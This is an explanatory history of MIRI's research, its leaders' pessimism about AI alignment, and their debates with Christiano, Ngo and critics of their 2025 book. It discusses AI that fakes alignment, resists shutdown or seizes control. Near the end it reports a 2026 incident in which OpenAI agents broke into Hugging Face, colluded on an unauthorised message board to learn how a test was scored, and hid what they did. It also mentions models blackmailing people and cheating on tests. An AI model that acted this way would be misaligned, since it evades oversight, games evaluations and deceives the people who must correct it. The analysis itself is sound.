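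These scores are low, but MIRI warned against using them to judge its overall progress, because it had kept more research private than Garrabrant expected. It then stopped making such predictions because it could not tell what it would disclose. For several years, outsiders had been able to compare MIRI's forecasts with its results, but from 2019 they had only MIRI's own description of its progress.

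### What former staff could add

In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021), Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, recalled a conference in early 2017 where another participant joked about a "short timelines bug" going round. A prominent researcher was apparently persuading people that human-level AI was 5 to 15 years away, and MIRI's leaders had come to similar views.

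Taylor wrote that MIRI then became very secretive, even internally. Researchers were told not to ask one another what they were working on, because someone on a secret project might have to reveal that it was secret. They could talk to an executive, who would put people with similar projects in touch. Taylor learned almost nothing about the private work.

This seems to conflict with one of the reasons MIRI gave for the policy in 2018, which was that it let people share ideas with colleagues first and worry about safety later. A rule against asking colleagues about their work would prevent much of that sharing. MIRI may have relaxed the rule after Taylor left, or different groups may have worked under different rules.

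Taylor also disagreed with her colleagues about how soon AGI would come. People tried hard to change her mind and discouraged her from writing a blog post with her own estimate, arguing that open discussion of the subject would bring AI sooner. In October 2017 she had a psychotic episode, which involved psychedelic drugs, and spent time in hospital. She had come to believe that she could destroy everything through subtle movements of her mind. She asked whether this was so surprising when people had spent more than a year encouraging her to think that a blog post might help destroy the world.

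But she also said she had enjoyed the conversations at MIRI and done some of her best research there, and that she thought many ordinary companies harm their employees too.

Soares replied that he was sad about what had happened to her and believed she was truthfully reporting what she remembered. But he recognised some of the conversations and thought she had misunderstood them. For example, she had written that he often said "we" must use a limited AI to design nanotechnology that could emulate a human being. He said this was only his best concrete idea at the time, he was not especially confident in it, and by "we" he meant humanity rather than MIRI. He did not go through her claims one by one, and he did not address the rule about colleagues' projects.

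Others in the discussion were divided. One pointed out that military contractors routinely forbid staff to discuss classified work with colleagues who don't need to know. A former employee of both MIRI and CFAR said they had not much enjoyed working at either, but for ordinary workplace reasons unrelated to Taylor's complaints.

Taylor can describe first-hand how the secrecy felt and some of the rules in 2017. She left before most of the hiring and was never told what the secret projects were, so she can't say whether the research was any good.

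### "Largely failed"

MIRI reported on the new research every year, and its reports became steadily gloomier while its spending rose.

| Year | Spending | MIRI's description of the new research |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | About $1.9 million | "Very preliminary and exploratory" |
| 2018 | Just over $3.75 million | "Steady and significant" progress, but significantly slower than it wanted |
| 2019 | About $6 million | Slower than expected, with "a sense of steady progress" |
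| 2020 | Slightly above $7.4 million (expected) | "Limited progress" |

The figure for 2017 is an outside estimate, and MIRI's budget that year was $2.1 million. The spending figures also include all of MIRI's other work. MIRI spent more than planned in 2020, largely because it moved staff out of Berkeley and took other COVID-19 precautions.

In 2018, MIRI attributed part of the delay to the usual difficulties of developing software. By December 2019, the trouble seemed more fundamental. Soares told MIRI's donors that he felt less confused each week. He said that he and his colleagues would study an obstacle for hours, realise they had been thinking about it wrongly, and come away understanding it much better. Sometimes they found that one branch of mathematics, such as order theory (the study of rankings and other orderings), was the right tool for three problems that had looked unrelated.

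But he was disappointed that he had spent so much of the time improving his own understanding. He had expected more exciting results by then, though he still thought they would come "reasonably soon". This admission was an early sign of real trouble, but the charity reviewer gave it little weight, reasoning sensibly that organisations differ more in how much they boast than in how well they do.

A year later, Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", by which he meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left in it to keep it as their main work. Nobody had shown that the idea was impossible, and many people at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope for the underlying theory. A few of them stayed on to try to rescue it.

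He didn't know why it had failed, but offered three possibilities: MIRI had carried the project out badly, the subject was too hard, or the theory was wrong. A better team might succeed with the same ideas if MIRI's execution was at fault, but it would waste its time if the theory was wrong.

MIRI kept its theory and code private, so outside researchers can't help settle this question by examining them for the mistake, as they normally could. In 2018 Soares had listed the loss of outside criticism among the drawbacks of secrecy. That loss probably did the most harm at this point, when the people who knew the project best couldn't say what had gone wrong.

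MIRI had enough money to continue the push. The charity reviewer estimated that it had about $13.4 million in cash and pledges at the end of 2020, enough for two more years. In 2018, MIRI had thought that good engineers could now turn their time into progress on alignment. It came close to hiring as many as it wanted, but progress still didn't come fast enough.

Soares lost hope partly because progress was too slow. Slow, steady progress is good enough in most sciences, but alignment researchers need an answer before somebody builds AGI. If a line of research needs another 20 years and AGI will arrive in 10, the research will be too late however sound it is. The people doing it should try something that could finish in time, even if it is less likely to work. Soares thought MIRI was in roughly this position, though he gave no dates.

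The pandemic may have led MIRI to drop its 2017 research sooner. Many of the researchers spent 2020 living and working together in quieter places outside the city, and found that they ran more decisive experiments and changed course more readily. MIRI described dropping the research as the biggest of those changes. Some staff moved to other experiments, and others left because their skills no longer fitted what MIRI needed. A year later, the charity reviewer reported that most of the engineers had gone. The reviewer had given MIRI little credit for the secret research to begin with, so their opinion of the organization hardly changed.

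MIRI continued its work on agent foundations, and a staff member had to correct a reader who thought MIRI was abandoning it. The public part of this work in 2020 included two new mathematical frameworks. Garrabrant's "Cartesian frames" concern where an agent ends and its surroundings begin. In his framework, this boundary depends on how one chooses to divide up the situation, whereas most theories take it for granted. "Infra-Bayesianism", by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, is about how to reason when the truth may not be among the possibilities one can consider, which is the normal situation for any mind smaller than the world it lives in.

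One of the most widely useful results of these years also came from the public research. *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger, Garrabrant and three outside collaborators, analysed the danger, which Soares had illustrated with evolution and ice cream, that training produces a system that is itself an optimiser with a goal of its own. It gave other researchers a vocabulary for discussing this problem with gradient descent, the training method everyone was still using.

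In December 2020, MIRI had not yet given up on its larger aim. Soares still wanted to find a project with a real chance of getting the first AGI built on foundations that people could align. MIRI considered hosting several approaches at once, committing to an entirely new one, or carrying over some ideas from the old research. Although MIRI had lost faith in its own approach, its research leaders remained pessimistic about most of the other alignment proposals they had seen, and said that whatever MIRI did next was unlikely to resemble them.

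## Why did MIRI's leaders say in 2021 and 2022 that humanity would probably fail, and has evidence since borne them out?

MIRI spent 2021 looking for a plan to replace the research it had given up on, but its leaders found none they believed in. They began to explain in public why they expected humanity to fail. That September, Yudkowsky took questions from invited guests, most of them anonymous, in an online chat. MIRI published the transcript on 11 November as *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*.

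When a guest asked what he would have all alignment researchers work on if he could decide, he said he didn't know. The situation looked "incredibly grim" to him, and he didn't see a way out through hard work alone. He thought the most people could do was prepare for a "miracle", by which he meant any surprise that made the problem easier than he believed.

MIRI's leaders had been pessimistic for years. A newspaper reported in 2014 that Soares saw only a 5% chance of building good enough safeguards into advanced AI. Rob Bensinger later recalled that some important people in AI impressed Soares at a conference in Puerto Rico, and that he became more hopeful for a while, then less hopeful again. By 2021, Soares and Yudkowsky had no alignment research of their own that they wanted to concentrate on, which left them more time to write. They had also come to think that franker discussion might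 do some good.

Another guest asked whether the main obstacle was technical or getting people to cooperate, and Yudkowsky said it was technical. He imagined DeepMind building AGI first. If no government stole the code immediately, another company would have AGI about a year later. If that company was Anthropic, it might be careful too. But within another two years the technology would reach Facebook, intelligence agencies and hobbyists, and one of them would run it with enough computing power to kill everyone. The first builders would have between a few months and two years to align an AI strong enough to stop all the others, and he didn't think anyone could do it that fast.

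A guest said this sounded like a coordination problem after all, since humanity could agree not to build the AI. Yudkowsky replied that he hadn't been considering anything so unlikely. He had written fiction about a world that shut down its computer industry, but he said "Earth was never going to go down that route."

He also doubted that frightening the public would help. It might delay AGI by three months or two years, but he couldn't see what anyone would do with the extra time. Officials might take the fear as a reason for their own country to build AGI first.

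Andrew Critch, a former MIRI researcher, reminded Yudkowsky that this kind of gloom can be self-fulfilling, because people who think cooperation is impossible won't try it. Yudkowsky therefore added a preface, in which he wrote that some of the leading people at DeepMind and Anthropic would probably rather cooperate than destroy the world, and that anyone who felt the same should consider joining them, even if it only delayed the end of the world by a year.

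Yudkowsky had a low opinion of most other alignment research. He thought people chose projects they knew would succeed and lead to a publishable paper, which ruled out the hard problems. He gave Paul Christiano credit for trying to have foundational ideas, but thought all of them were wrong. He respected Christopher Olah's attempts to understand what happens inside neural networks, but expected them to achieve far too little, far too late. He also thought more money would not obviously help, since it would mostly pay for more weak papers.

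### The debates with Ngo and Christiano

MIRI followed the chat with a series of written debates, which it published almost unedited so that readers could see the disagreements as they happened. Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Richard Ngo held the first ones on Discord, with Soares as moderator. Ngo thought Yudkowsky relied too heavily on powerful abstract ideas that become less decisive in the real world.

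Ngo's example was recursive self-improvement, the idea that an AI would become superintelligent by repeatedly rewriting itself. Yudkowsky had defended it in 2008 against the economist Robin Hanson, who expected much slower progress. Researchers instead got rapid progress by giving fairly simple systems far more computing power, without any self-improvement. Yudkowsky agreed that he had not foreseen this. He thought he had concentrated on the most interesting way Hanson could be wrong and missed a more boring one. He still believed that an AI would improve itself explosively if it was smart enough and people lost control of it.

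Ngo instead concluded that "consequentialism", the idea now behind most of Yudkowsky's fears, might also turn out to be less central than Yudkowsky expected, just as self-improvement had. A consequentialist mind searches for actions that lead to a particular result. It can settle on deceiving people, or taking control from them, as a useful step towards almost any result, even if nobody has ever rewarded the AI for doing so.

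Yudkowsky granted that there might well be another revolution in AI before AGI, but he compared expecting one that happened to save humanity to expecting to win the lottery because the first ball matched. When Ngo asked how likely a miracle was to save humanity, he said only that it was less than 10%, largely because people seemed unprepared to take advantage of one.

Ngo is right that someone who failed to predict a revolution in their own field should be less sure of their other predictions. That is a reason to widen the range of estimates, and some of the added possibilities are worse. The surprise mostly suggested that there was less time before AGI than expected.

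According to Soares, much of the debate came down to whether an AI that is not yet dangerous could end the period of danger. If not, would there at least be a long period in which people could study such AIs and learn to align them, so that they were ready for the dangerous ones? (Ngo and Yudkowsky had by then been arguing for some time about what a utility function is.)

Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about how smoothly AI would improve. Christiano expected a fairly continuous rise, with each impressive system following a slightly less impressive one. Yudkowsky looked for cases that broke the pattern, such as EfficientZero, a program reported to have learned Atari games from only 100,000 frames of play. The question matters because a smooth rise would give people practice on weaker systems that resemble the dangerous ones. But Christiano still thought the world could go from feeling large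 effects of AI to being unrecognisable within a few years, possibly within months.

### "Death With Dignity"

On 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky announced on LessWrong that MIRI had a new strategy, "Death With Dignity". He wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment or even try very hard, so people should aim to help humanity die with slightly more dignity.

He defined dignity as an increase in humanity's log odds of survival. If p is the probability that humanity survives, its log odds are

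log₂(p / (1 − p))

and each extra unit, or bit, doubles the odds. A project that raises the chance of survival from 1% to 2% earns about one bit. So does one that raises it from 50% to 67%, although the second adds about 17 percentage points and the first adds only one.

Someone choosing between two projects with known effects will pick the same one whether they measure by probability or by log odds, because a higher probability always means higher log odds. The change was mainly meant to help people keep working when their efforts seemed hopeless. Anyone who cares only about whether humanity survives may see little point in raising the chance from 1% to 2%, but on Yudkowsky's scale that is a real achievement.

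Much of the post warned against desperate schemes. People sometimes argue that everyone will die unless some convenient assumption is true, so they may as well act as if it is. Yudkowsky replied that they rarely stop at one assumption. If someone makes three independent ones, each with a 30% chance of being true, the probability of the world they are planning for is

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027

or less than 3%. He thought people should keep working in the world as it really looked, so that they would be in a good position if something unexpected gave them a chance. He also told readers not to lie or break their other ethical rules to save the world, because it wouldn't work.

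The post ended with an imaginary reader asking whether it was all an April Fool's joke. Yudkowsky answered "Why, of course!" and then told the reader to decide by working out what was true. Many people were confused, and Bensinger explained in a comment that Yudkowsky and Soares endorsed that only the title and that last answer were jokes. He said Yudkowsky really was that pessimistic, and that a plurality of MIRI's research leaders, weighted by their influence over decisions, also thought humanity's chances were very low. But MIRI had not given up on reducing the danger, and did not require its staff to share this view or think in terms of dignity.

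MIRI's researchers disagreed about how great the danger was. In a survey a year earlier, five of them had put it at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%. Five answers may not represent the whole team, but they show that some people at MIRI thought humanity had a reasonable chance.

Some readers accepted the bleak forecast but disliked the advice. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022) calls Yudkowsky's framing demotivating and depressing. A card player's "outs" are the cards that could still win a losing hand, and playing to them means trying to win. In practice the two attitudes lead to much the same work, as long as people who play to their outs don't pretend that success is likely.

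### The argument of "AGI Ruin"

Yudkowsky had not yet set out his reasons in one place. He had tried several times to write a well-organised account and failed, so on 5 June 2022 he published a badly organised one. *AGI Ruin* lists 43 points, and the main argument runs roughly like this:

1. Soon after one group can build an AI capable of destroying the world, several others will be able to.
2. The first group to run an AI that powerful has to get alignment right on its first attempt, since a failure kills everyone.
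3. It can only train the AI safely while the AI is weak, and good behaviour learned then may not last when the AI becomes powerful.
4. Training selects for how an AI behaves and doesn't settle what it wants.
5. Nobody can avoid these problems by building a weaker, safer AI, because it would not be able to stop the other groups.

Yudkowsky would have accepted an AI that could perform a pivotal act (one that stops everyone else from building a dangerous AGI) with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He thought people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future with all the simple methods that really work. Scientists usually find such methods by trial and error, but he expected the first serious failure to kill everyone.

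Christiano replied two weeks later in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He began with 19 points of agreement, including that powerful AI had a good chance of permanently disempowering humanity and that no existing plan was very likely to work without many changes. His main complaint was that Yudkowsky was far more confident in his conclusions than his arguments justified.

Yudkowsky guessed that within two years of one group becoming able to destroy the world, five more would be able to as well. He thought that restraint by the strongest groups would only delay this, unless progress in both computer chips and software stopped everywhere. Christiano agreed that persuading the world not to build powerful AI would be very hard, and that countries often fail at easier kinds of cooperation. But he thought it was much more likely to succeed than Yudkowsky's overall estimate of humanity's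 chances implied. Yudkowsky gave no detailed argument that a halt was impossible, so this part of his pessimism rested mostly on his general impression of governments.

Christiano agreed that people would have to get alignment right on the first attempt that mattered, but he thought they could learn useful things beforehand. Researchers can build small models of alignment failures, test methods for reading neural networks, and work on theoretical questions they already know they can't yet answer. But nothing forces a company to do this before it builds AGI, because it can make valuable products without solving alignment. Christiano thought this made the problem vastly harder for institutions, but not so much harder as a scientific question.

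One reader suggested a position between Yudkowsky's and Christiano's, that even excellent experiments might prevent only the embarrassing failures and leave some fatal ones that nobody had thought of. How much this matters depends on how long people must run dangerous systems before they understand them, and neither man could measure that.

An AI has to be trained in safe conditions, because developers can't let it kill people and then mark that as a mistake, but what it learns has to hold in dangerous conditions too. Yudkowsky compared this to training a system on a great deal of arithmetic and then teaching it, as an exception, that 222 + 222 = 555. The system might give that answer for a while, but the exception would become more likely to break as the system got better at arithmetic. He thought that letting people switch it off would be a similar exception for an AI that was good at achieving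 goals, because it can achieve hardly anything once it is off.

In 2022, Soares called the same worry the "sharp left turn". An AI's abilities might suddenly start working in a much wider range of situations, while the good behaviour people had trained into it failed to carry over. In another post that year, he complained that most other researchers' plans missed this and other hard parts of the problem.

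Christiano thought developers could keep training an AI as it gradually became more capable, so each step would take it only a little beyond what they had already tested. *Thoughts on List of Lethalities*, another response to Yudkowsky's list, agrees that operating at a high level of intelligence is very different from operating at a lower one, but weakly disagrees that the change would be abrupt.

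They also disagreed about how many problems would show up early. Yudkowsky pointed out that an AI might learn to look aligned in order to fool its makers. If this problem first appears at a typical time, about half of the others will appear only after it, when the makers can no longer trust what they see. Christiano replied that researchers can study deception in advance. In his view, everyone dies if they fail to solve it, but if they succeed, they can see the remaining problems and work on those. His reply removes the reason to count all the later problems as additional dangers, but a great deal still depends on solving deception.

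**What the AI wants.** Yudkowsky relied partly on the example of evolution, which selected for reproduction but produced people who use contraception. His more general reason was that a reward depends on what sensors or people report, and an AI can get a good report by deceiving the people or taking control of the sensors. No known pattern of webcam pixels guarantees that the people outside the picture are safe. Training by reward alone therefore can't distinguish an AI that cares about people from one that cares about the report.

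Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, replied by drawing a different conclusion from the same example. Human genes can't contain a description of a dog or a friend, and they shape a growing mind with fairly crude rewards. Yet people reliably come to care about dogs and friends, not just about the feelings they get from them. Turner concluded that there must be some way for a simple process to make a mind care about things in the world. Another commenter accepted this but noted that designers also have to be able to choose what the AI will care about, and the human example doesn't show that anyone can do that.

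Christiano thought animal breeding was a better comparison than natural selection, because developers can see what training produces and deliberately adjust it. He guessed that people bred for friendliness and obedience would quite likely stay that way throughout the present range of human abilities, but thought it plausible that this would break down somewhere very far above it. If so, much depends on how much useful work AIs could do before reaching that point.

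Yudkowsky argued that building a safe but weak AI wouldn't stop Facebook from destroying the world six months later. His usual example of a pivotal act, one that would prevent such a disaster, was burning all the world's GPUs. He said he didn't recommend this and used it only to show roughly how powerful the AI would have to be. An AI that powerful would make plans that people couldn't make themselves, so people couldn't check them either.

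Christiano thought the search for a pivotal act was misguided because aligned AIs could make the world safer in many smaller ways. They could speed up alignment research, demonstrate convincingly that unaligned AI is dangerous, and take up the opportunities that an unaligned AI might have used to grow. He also thought that in almost every kind of research, checking a solution is much easier than finding one, so he saw no reason to assume that people couldn't check an AI's work on alignment.

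Christiano also objected that a company powerful enough to take away the world's computers could impose any other order it liked. Governments would rightly see it as a threat to their existence, and he thought Yudkowsky badly underestimated how strongly they would respond. He found it strange to prefer this plan to ordinary political influence when Yudkowsky himself thought building the AI would almost certainly kill everyone.

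The weakest part of "AGI Ruin" is its treatment of what weak AI could do. Yudkowsky makes a good case that no weak AI could save the world by one dramatic act, but it doesn't follow that many modest uses of AI couldn't together be enough. *Thoughts on List of Lethalities* predicted that such uses wouldn't speed up alignment research enough, but acknowledged some uncertainty, which seems about right for 2022.

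*Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* divides the people in this debate into "Prosers", who lean towards Christiano's view, and "Poets", who lean towards Yudkowsky's. "Proser" comes from "prosaic alignment", the attempt to align AIs built by roughly the methods people already use.

### Did MIRI's failure show that others would fail?

In December 2020, MIRI said that its main research had largely failed and that it was still pessimistic about most of the alternatives. Its leaders were pessimistic about those alternatives before their own project failed, so the failure can't have been their main reason.

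It would in any case have been a poor reason. Suppose someone initially gave a 50% chance that alignment was too hard for anyone to solve in time. If it was, MIRI was certain to fail. If it wasn't, a research team of about 20 people might still have had only a 10% chance of solving it, and so a 90% chance of failing. After hearing that MIRI had failed, the person should put the probability that the problem is too hard at

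(0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 0.53

which is hardly different from where they started. The numbers are only an illustration, but the result will be similar whenever a small team would probably have failed either way.

MIRI was also unusual in trying to replace gradient descent, while most other researchers were trying to align systems trained by it. Those researchers can learn much about their own prospects from MIRI's failure only if the subject was too hard, which was just one of the explanations Soares had considered. Even then, the lesson may only be that they shouldn't try to replace gradient descent.

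Yudkowsky wrote in "AGI Ruin" that MIRI's work on corrigibility, or getting an AI to accept correction, had not produced a coherent description of an agent that would let people shut it down but wouldn't try to cause the shutdown itself. That difficulty doesn't depend on how the agent is trained. Christiano thought MIRI's failure to find a formula was not much evidence that corrigibility was unworkable. In his opinion, society had spent very little effort on alignment, and MIRI would also have failed at most of the problems that established sciences routinely solve.

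Yudkowsky's pessimism about other people's work rested mainly on the theoretical argument he later set out in "AGI Ruin", and on his judgement that hardly anyone was facing the hardest parts of the problem. He told the guests at the 2021 chat that he could foresee many dead ends that others couldn't. How much weight this claim deserves depends on his record. In 2008 he had said that a superintelligence would be able to work out how proteins fold, and he was pleased when AlphaFold 2, a DeepMind program far short of superintelligence, did it. Christiano brought up Yudkowsky's mistaken bet that physicists would not find the Higgs boson, and his expectation that AI would come from a small group instead of a large industry. Christiano also said that Yudkowsky had not engaged with the best versions of the proposals he dismissed.

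MIRI's failure mattered a lot to anyone who already agreed that systems trained by gradient descent are too opaque to align. For Yudkowsky and Soares, it removed the route they had trusted most. It mattered much less to people who thought gradient descent might be good enough.

### The book and its critics

Yudkowsky and Soares restated their argument for a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. They argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods will have preferences its makers did not choose and cannot predict. They also argue that engineers can test their ideas only while an AI is too weak to kill everyone, and that the ideas then have to work once it is strong enough. An online supplement offers six kinds of evidence from real systems, including cases of AI models blackmailing people in tests, cheating on programming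 tasks, or encouraging users' delusions.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), the three founders of the AI company Mechanize, were not persuaded. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, they complained that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory made no clear predictions about AIs weaker than a superintelligence, so nobody could test it. They objected that Yudkowsky and Soares count an AI's bad behaviour in their favour but say that good behaviour may only be an act. A colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, they argued, but it would be silly to think so without specific evidence.

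The comparison assumes that we can predict an AI's behavior as well as a colleague's. We know what to expect of a colleague because we have known many people, and hardly any of them poison their workmates. We have no such experience of minds more capable than ours. Companies also train AIs to seem friendly, so their friendliness is less informative than a stranger's would be. Still, when an AI stays helpful in millions of new situations, that is at least some evidence that training does more than make it seem friendly.

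The critics also thought the book's examples of AI blackmail, flattery and antisemitism suggested human-like drives, rather than the alien ones Yudkowsky and Soares saw in them. A commenter replied that this hardly matters, since a superintelligent person with selfish aims might be a disaster too. The examples support the claim that companies don't reliably get the behaviour they are trying to train, but they are weaker evidence about what an AI would want if it had much more power.

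Barnett and colleagues made a better point about evolution. Natural selection can act only on genes, which contain none of what an animal learns during its life, whereas gradient descent adjusts every parameter of the network directly. They thought gradient descent was more like the way a person learns, and noted that a child raised where everyone condemns lending at interest will probably come to condemn it too. Yudkowsky had anticipated a similar objection in 2022. He answered that evolution is the only process we have seen produce a general intelligence, and that it lost control of the result. One example is a good reason to worry, but it can't justify near certainty about a process that differs from evolution in several important ways.

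Their last main objection was that engineers usually make things safe by improving them repeatedly. They argued that there is a wide range between an AI that can't resist anyone and one that can defeat everyone. Microsoft is somewhere in the middle, since nobody can easily switch it off but it can't take over the world. AIs would pass through that range too, and people could learn from what went wrong. OpenAI's models had already become much more obedient between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because the company kept finding and fixing problems.

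The philosopher Will MacAskill made a similar criticism in his review. He hoped that people would use weaker AIs to help align slightly stronger ones, and so on up to superintelligence. Bensinger replied that developers mostly find shallow patches. For example, a model trained not to do something does it again when the user switches to Portuguese. He thought a slower transition would help only as much as giving medieval alchemists ten years instead of one to turn lead into gold.

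The two disagreed less than it first appeared. Bensinger had thought MacAskill wanted a race to superintelligence, but MacAskill explained that he didn't. MacAskill thought being able to slow AI down would be extremely valuable, and put the risk of an AI takeover at between 1% and 10%. Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, thought the book had invited this kind of argument. Many of its critics agreed that the situation was dangerous and that governments should act, but Yudkowsky and Soares had chosen to emphasise a much stronger claim, that superintelligence built on current trends would almost certainly kill everyone.

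### What has happened since

The debate now includes real incidents as well as theory. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026) reports that about 700 agents took part and that many of them tried to hide what they had done. The evaluation organisation METR investigated and found that the agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had been communicating on an unauthorised message board. Their main motive seemed to be to learn how OpenAI was scoring a test they were taking.

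Yudkowsky had warned about much of this. The agents pursued something their makers didn't intend, cooperated to get it, and concealed it. Hundreds of copies did the same thing at once, which makes it harder to dismiss as a rare lapse. But the agents were trying to get information about a test and showed no sign of trying to kill anyone. People found out, and as far as anyone knows there was no lasting harm. Barnett and his colleagues had said that AIs would go wrong in noticeable ways while people could still correct them, and this was such a case. The two sides disagree about whether the correction will hold in more capable agents.

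In October 2026, METR published a more general assessment of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of its models causing a catastrophe through misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

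METR's conclusion doesn't show that the models are misaligned, but if it is right, the lack of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence that alignment methods work, since even misaligned models might not have been able to cause one. Any safety that comes from the models' limited abilities will also shrink as they improve.

AIs are improving very fast. In 2021, responding to a report by the researcher Joe Carlsmith, Soares wrote that AIs which were really good at programming or proving theorems would be "a hair's breadth away" from full AGI. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI, Claude. The problem had been open since 1859. Either Soares was right and AGI is now very close, or AIs can do some extraordinary intellectual work well before they are dangerous in the way he feared, which is closer to what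 Christiano expected.

Yudkowsky has predicted the speed of AI progress better than Christiano, who lost a bet with him about how soon AI would reach a certain standard in mathematics. In 2018, Christiano had put the chance of a fast takeoff at about 30%, and he had said that losing the bet might raise his estimate to 50%. By "fast" he meant that the world economy would double in one year without first having doubled over four years. Such a takeoff could still leave much more time to react than the sudden jump Yudkowsky had in mind.

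AIs that do research are also relevant to Soares's worry that MIRI's own work was too slow. An AI that can do years of research in a few weeks might finish such work in time, but it can also help companies build AGI sooner. Whether it helps overall depends on which kind of research it speeds up more.

Alpöge's proof was written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, so nobody had to trust the AI that found it. There is no such check for a claim that an alignment method will work on an AI more powerful than any yet built. Christiano may still be right that people can judge such claims more easily than they can come up with them. But a capable AI that wanted to mislead them could write very convincing arguments, as Yudkowsky told a guest in 2021 who had suggested relying on people's judgment. An AI that helps with alignment has to be fairly trustworthy already, or its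 users have to limit it to work they can check in some other way.

Soares has become more worried as AI has advanced. In 2021 he gave an 85% chance of AGI by 2070. In October 2026, according to Gioino, Soares told a podcast that he thought it more than 50% likely that humanity did not have another decade. He compared this to watching someone play chess against the grandmaster Magnus Carlsen, when he would be sure who would win but not which piece would deliver checkmate. He also said that the outcome was not inevitable, and that the Hugging Face attack had given him some hope because it showed the public part of the danger without a disaster.

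Soares's estimate depends on how soon superintelligence will arrive and how likely it is to kill everyone if it does. Recent progress is good evidence that it could arrive within ten years. The evidence that it would be fatal is much less clear, and people who disagree about that will reach very different estimates. Someone who thinks superintelligence would have a 95% chance of killing everyone needs to give it only about a 53% chance of arriving within the decade to match Soares's figure. But someone who puts the chance of its killing everyone at 20% can't get above 20%, even if they are certain it will arrive.

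## Why did MIRI turn to governments and the public, and what has come of it?

In January 2024, MIRI announced a new strategy with three objectives. The first was to get the world's major governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. The second was to explain the danger to a broad audience, chiefly to make such an agreement possible. The third was to continue its research, which Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, expected to be a lower priority than the other two.

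MIRI's main plan was now to ask the world to shut AI down, although Yudkowsky had told his guests in 2021 that this would never happen.

### Less hope in research, more in the public

Bourgon gave two reasons for the change. MIRI had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, and its public statements had been received better than it expected. Until recently, it had put much more hope in using aligned AI to stop dangerous AI from spreading than in an international halt, which would obviously be hard to agree on and enforce.

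MIRI lost hope in its alignment research before it turned to governments and the public. MIRI (2024) said that it began to cut back this research in late 2020 and 2021, but didn't start moving into public awareness and governance until 2023. For about two years, it had no plan it believed in. Pessimism led MIRI to stop its earlier work, but it turned to governments because of the events of 2023.

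The bad news among those events was that OpenAI's language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 impressed some people at MIRI more than they had expected. These people now thought it more plausible that someone could build a world-destroying AGI with few or no new ideas. When MIRI polled most of its researchers that autumn, the median estimate was that AGI was nine years away. The mean was 14.6 years, raised by one researcher's estimate of 52.

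Many people who weren't specialists responded more sensibly to MIRI's argument than MIRI had expected. In February, Yudkowsky gave an interview to *Bankless*, a podcast mainly about cryptocurrency. In March, *TIME* magazine published his article "Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down". The article was the most visited page on the magazine's website for a week, and Harlan Stewart, who works on MIRI's communications, wrote that it led to some concerned questions at a White House press briefing.

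Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited scientists in AI, also said publicly that they were worried. Hundreds of researchers and public figures, including the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

At the end of 2023, Bourgon was one of 16 people at a US Senate forum on AI risk and "doomsday scenarios". Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, opened it by asking them for their "p(doom)", the probability they gave to an AI catastrophe, while senators and their staff took notes. MIRI would not have predicted anything like this at the start of the year.

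Bourgon (2023) told the senators in his *Written statement* that MIRI studied the technical challenges of making smarter-than-human AI safe. MIRI (2023) had announced the month before that technical research was no longer its top priority. But the description fit most of MIRI's history, which was presumably part of the reason for inviting him.

All this shows that people were willing to listen, but it is much weaker evidence that governments would close down part of a valuable industry, since reading an article or asking a witness for a number takes almost no effort. Bourgon wrote that policy efforts like MIRI's "seem very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan MIRI knew of seemed even less likely to work.

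Yudkowsky had made a similar comparison in 2001 and preferred a risky AI project to a ban that would probably fail. He preferred the ban in 2023 because he had come to expect the project to kill everyone. For example, someone who gives the project a 1% chance of ending well and the ban a 5% chance should choose the ban. MIRI did not publish figures for either. A failed campaign for a treaty also does far less damage than a superintelligence that goes wrong.

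### The halt and the off switch

In the *TIME* article, Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on new large training runs. A training run is the long computation that produces an AI model. For the most advanced models, it takes enormous numbers of specialised chips, which makes it easier for outsiders to find and stop than most other parts of AI development. MIRI wanted an international agreement "with actual teeth" to enforce the moratorium, because countries won't observe a moratorium for long if they think others are cheating.

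Yudkowsky wrote that states should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He meant that governments might do this to enforce an agreement, but the phrase was easy to quote out of context and mock. Later that year Gretta Duleba, who had helped edit the article before joining MIRI to run its communications, said they had not anticipated how people would receive the wording and was comfortable calling it a mistake. Duleba would have made the meaning clearer but did not say that the policy was wrong.

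MIRI doesn't want the halt to last forever, and would consider it "an enormous tragedy" if humanity never developed superintelligence. It thinks the halt should end once people understand these systems far better and can keep them away from careless or malicious users. But regulators may find it very hard to tell when those conditions have been met.

Soares suggested that researchers could stop trying to build AGI from scratch and work instead on enhancing human intelligence or running emulations of human brains on computers. He thought the risks would be much lower and it would be clearer whether the work had succeeded. He and Yudkowsky think people shouldn't attempt alignment at their current level of ability and should leave it to smarter successors. Others at MIRI have more hope for technical work.

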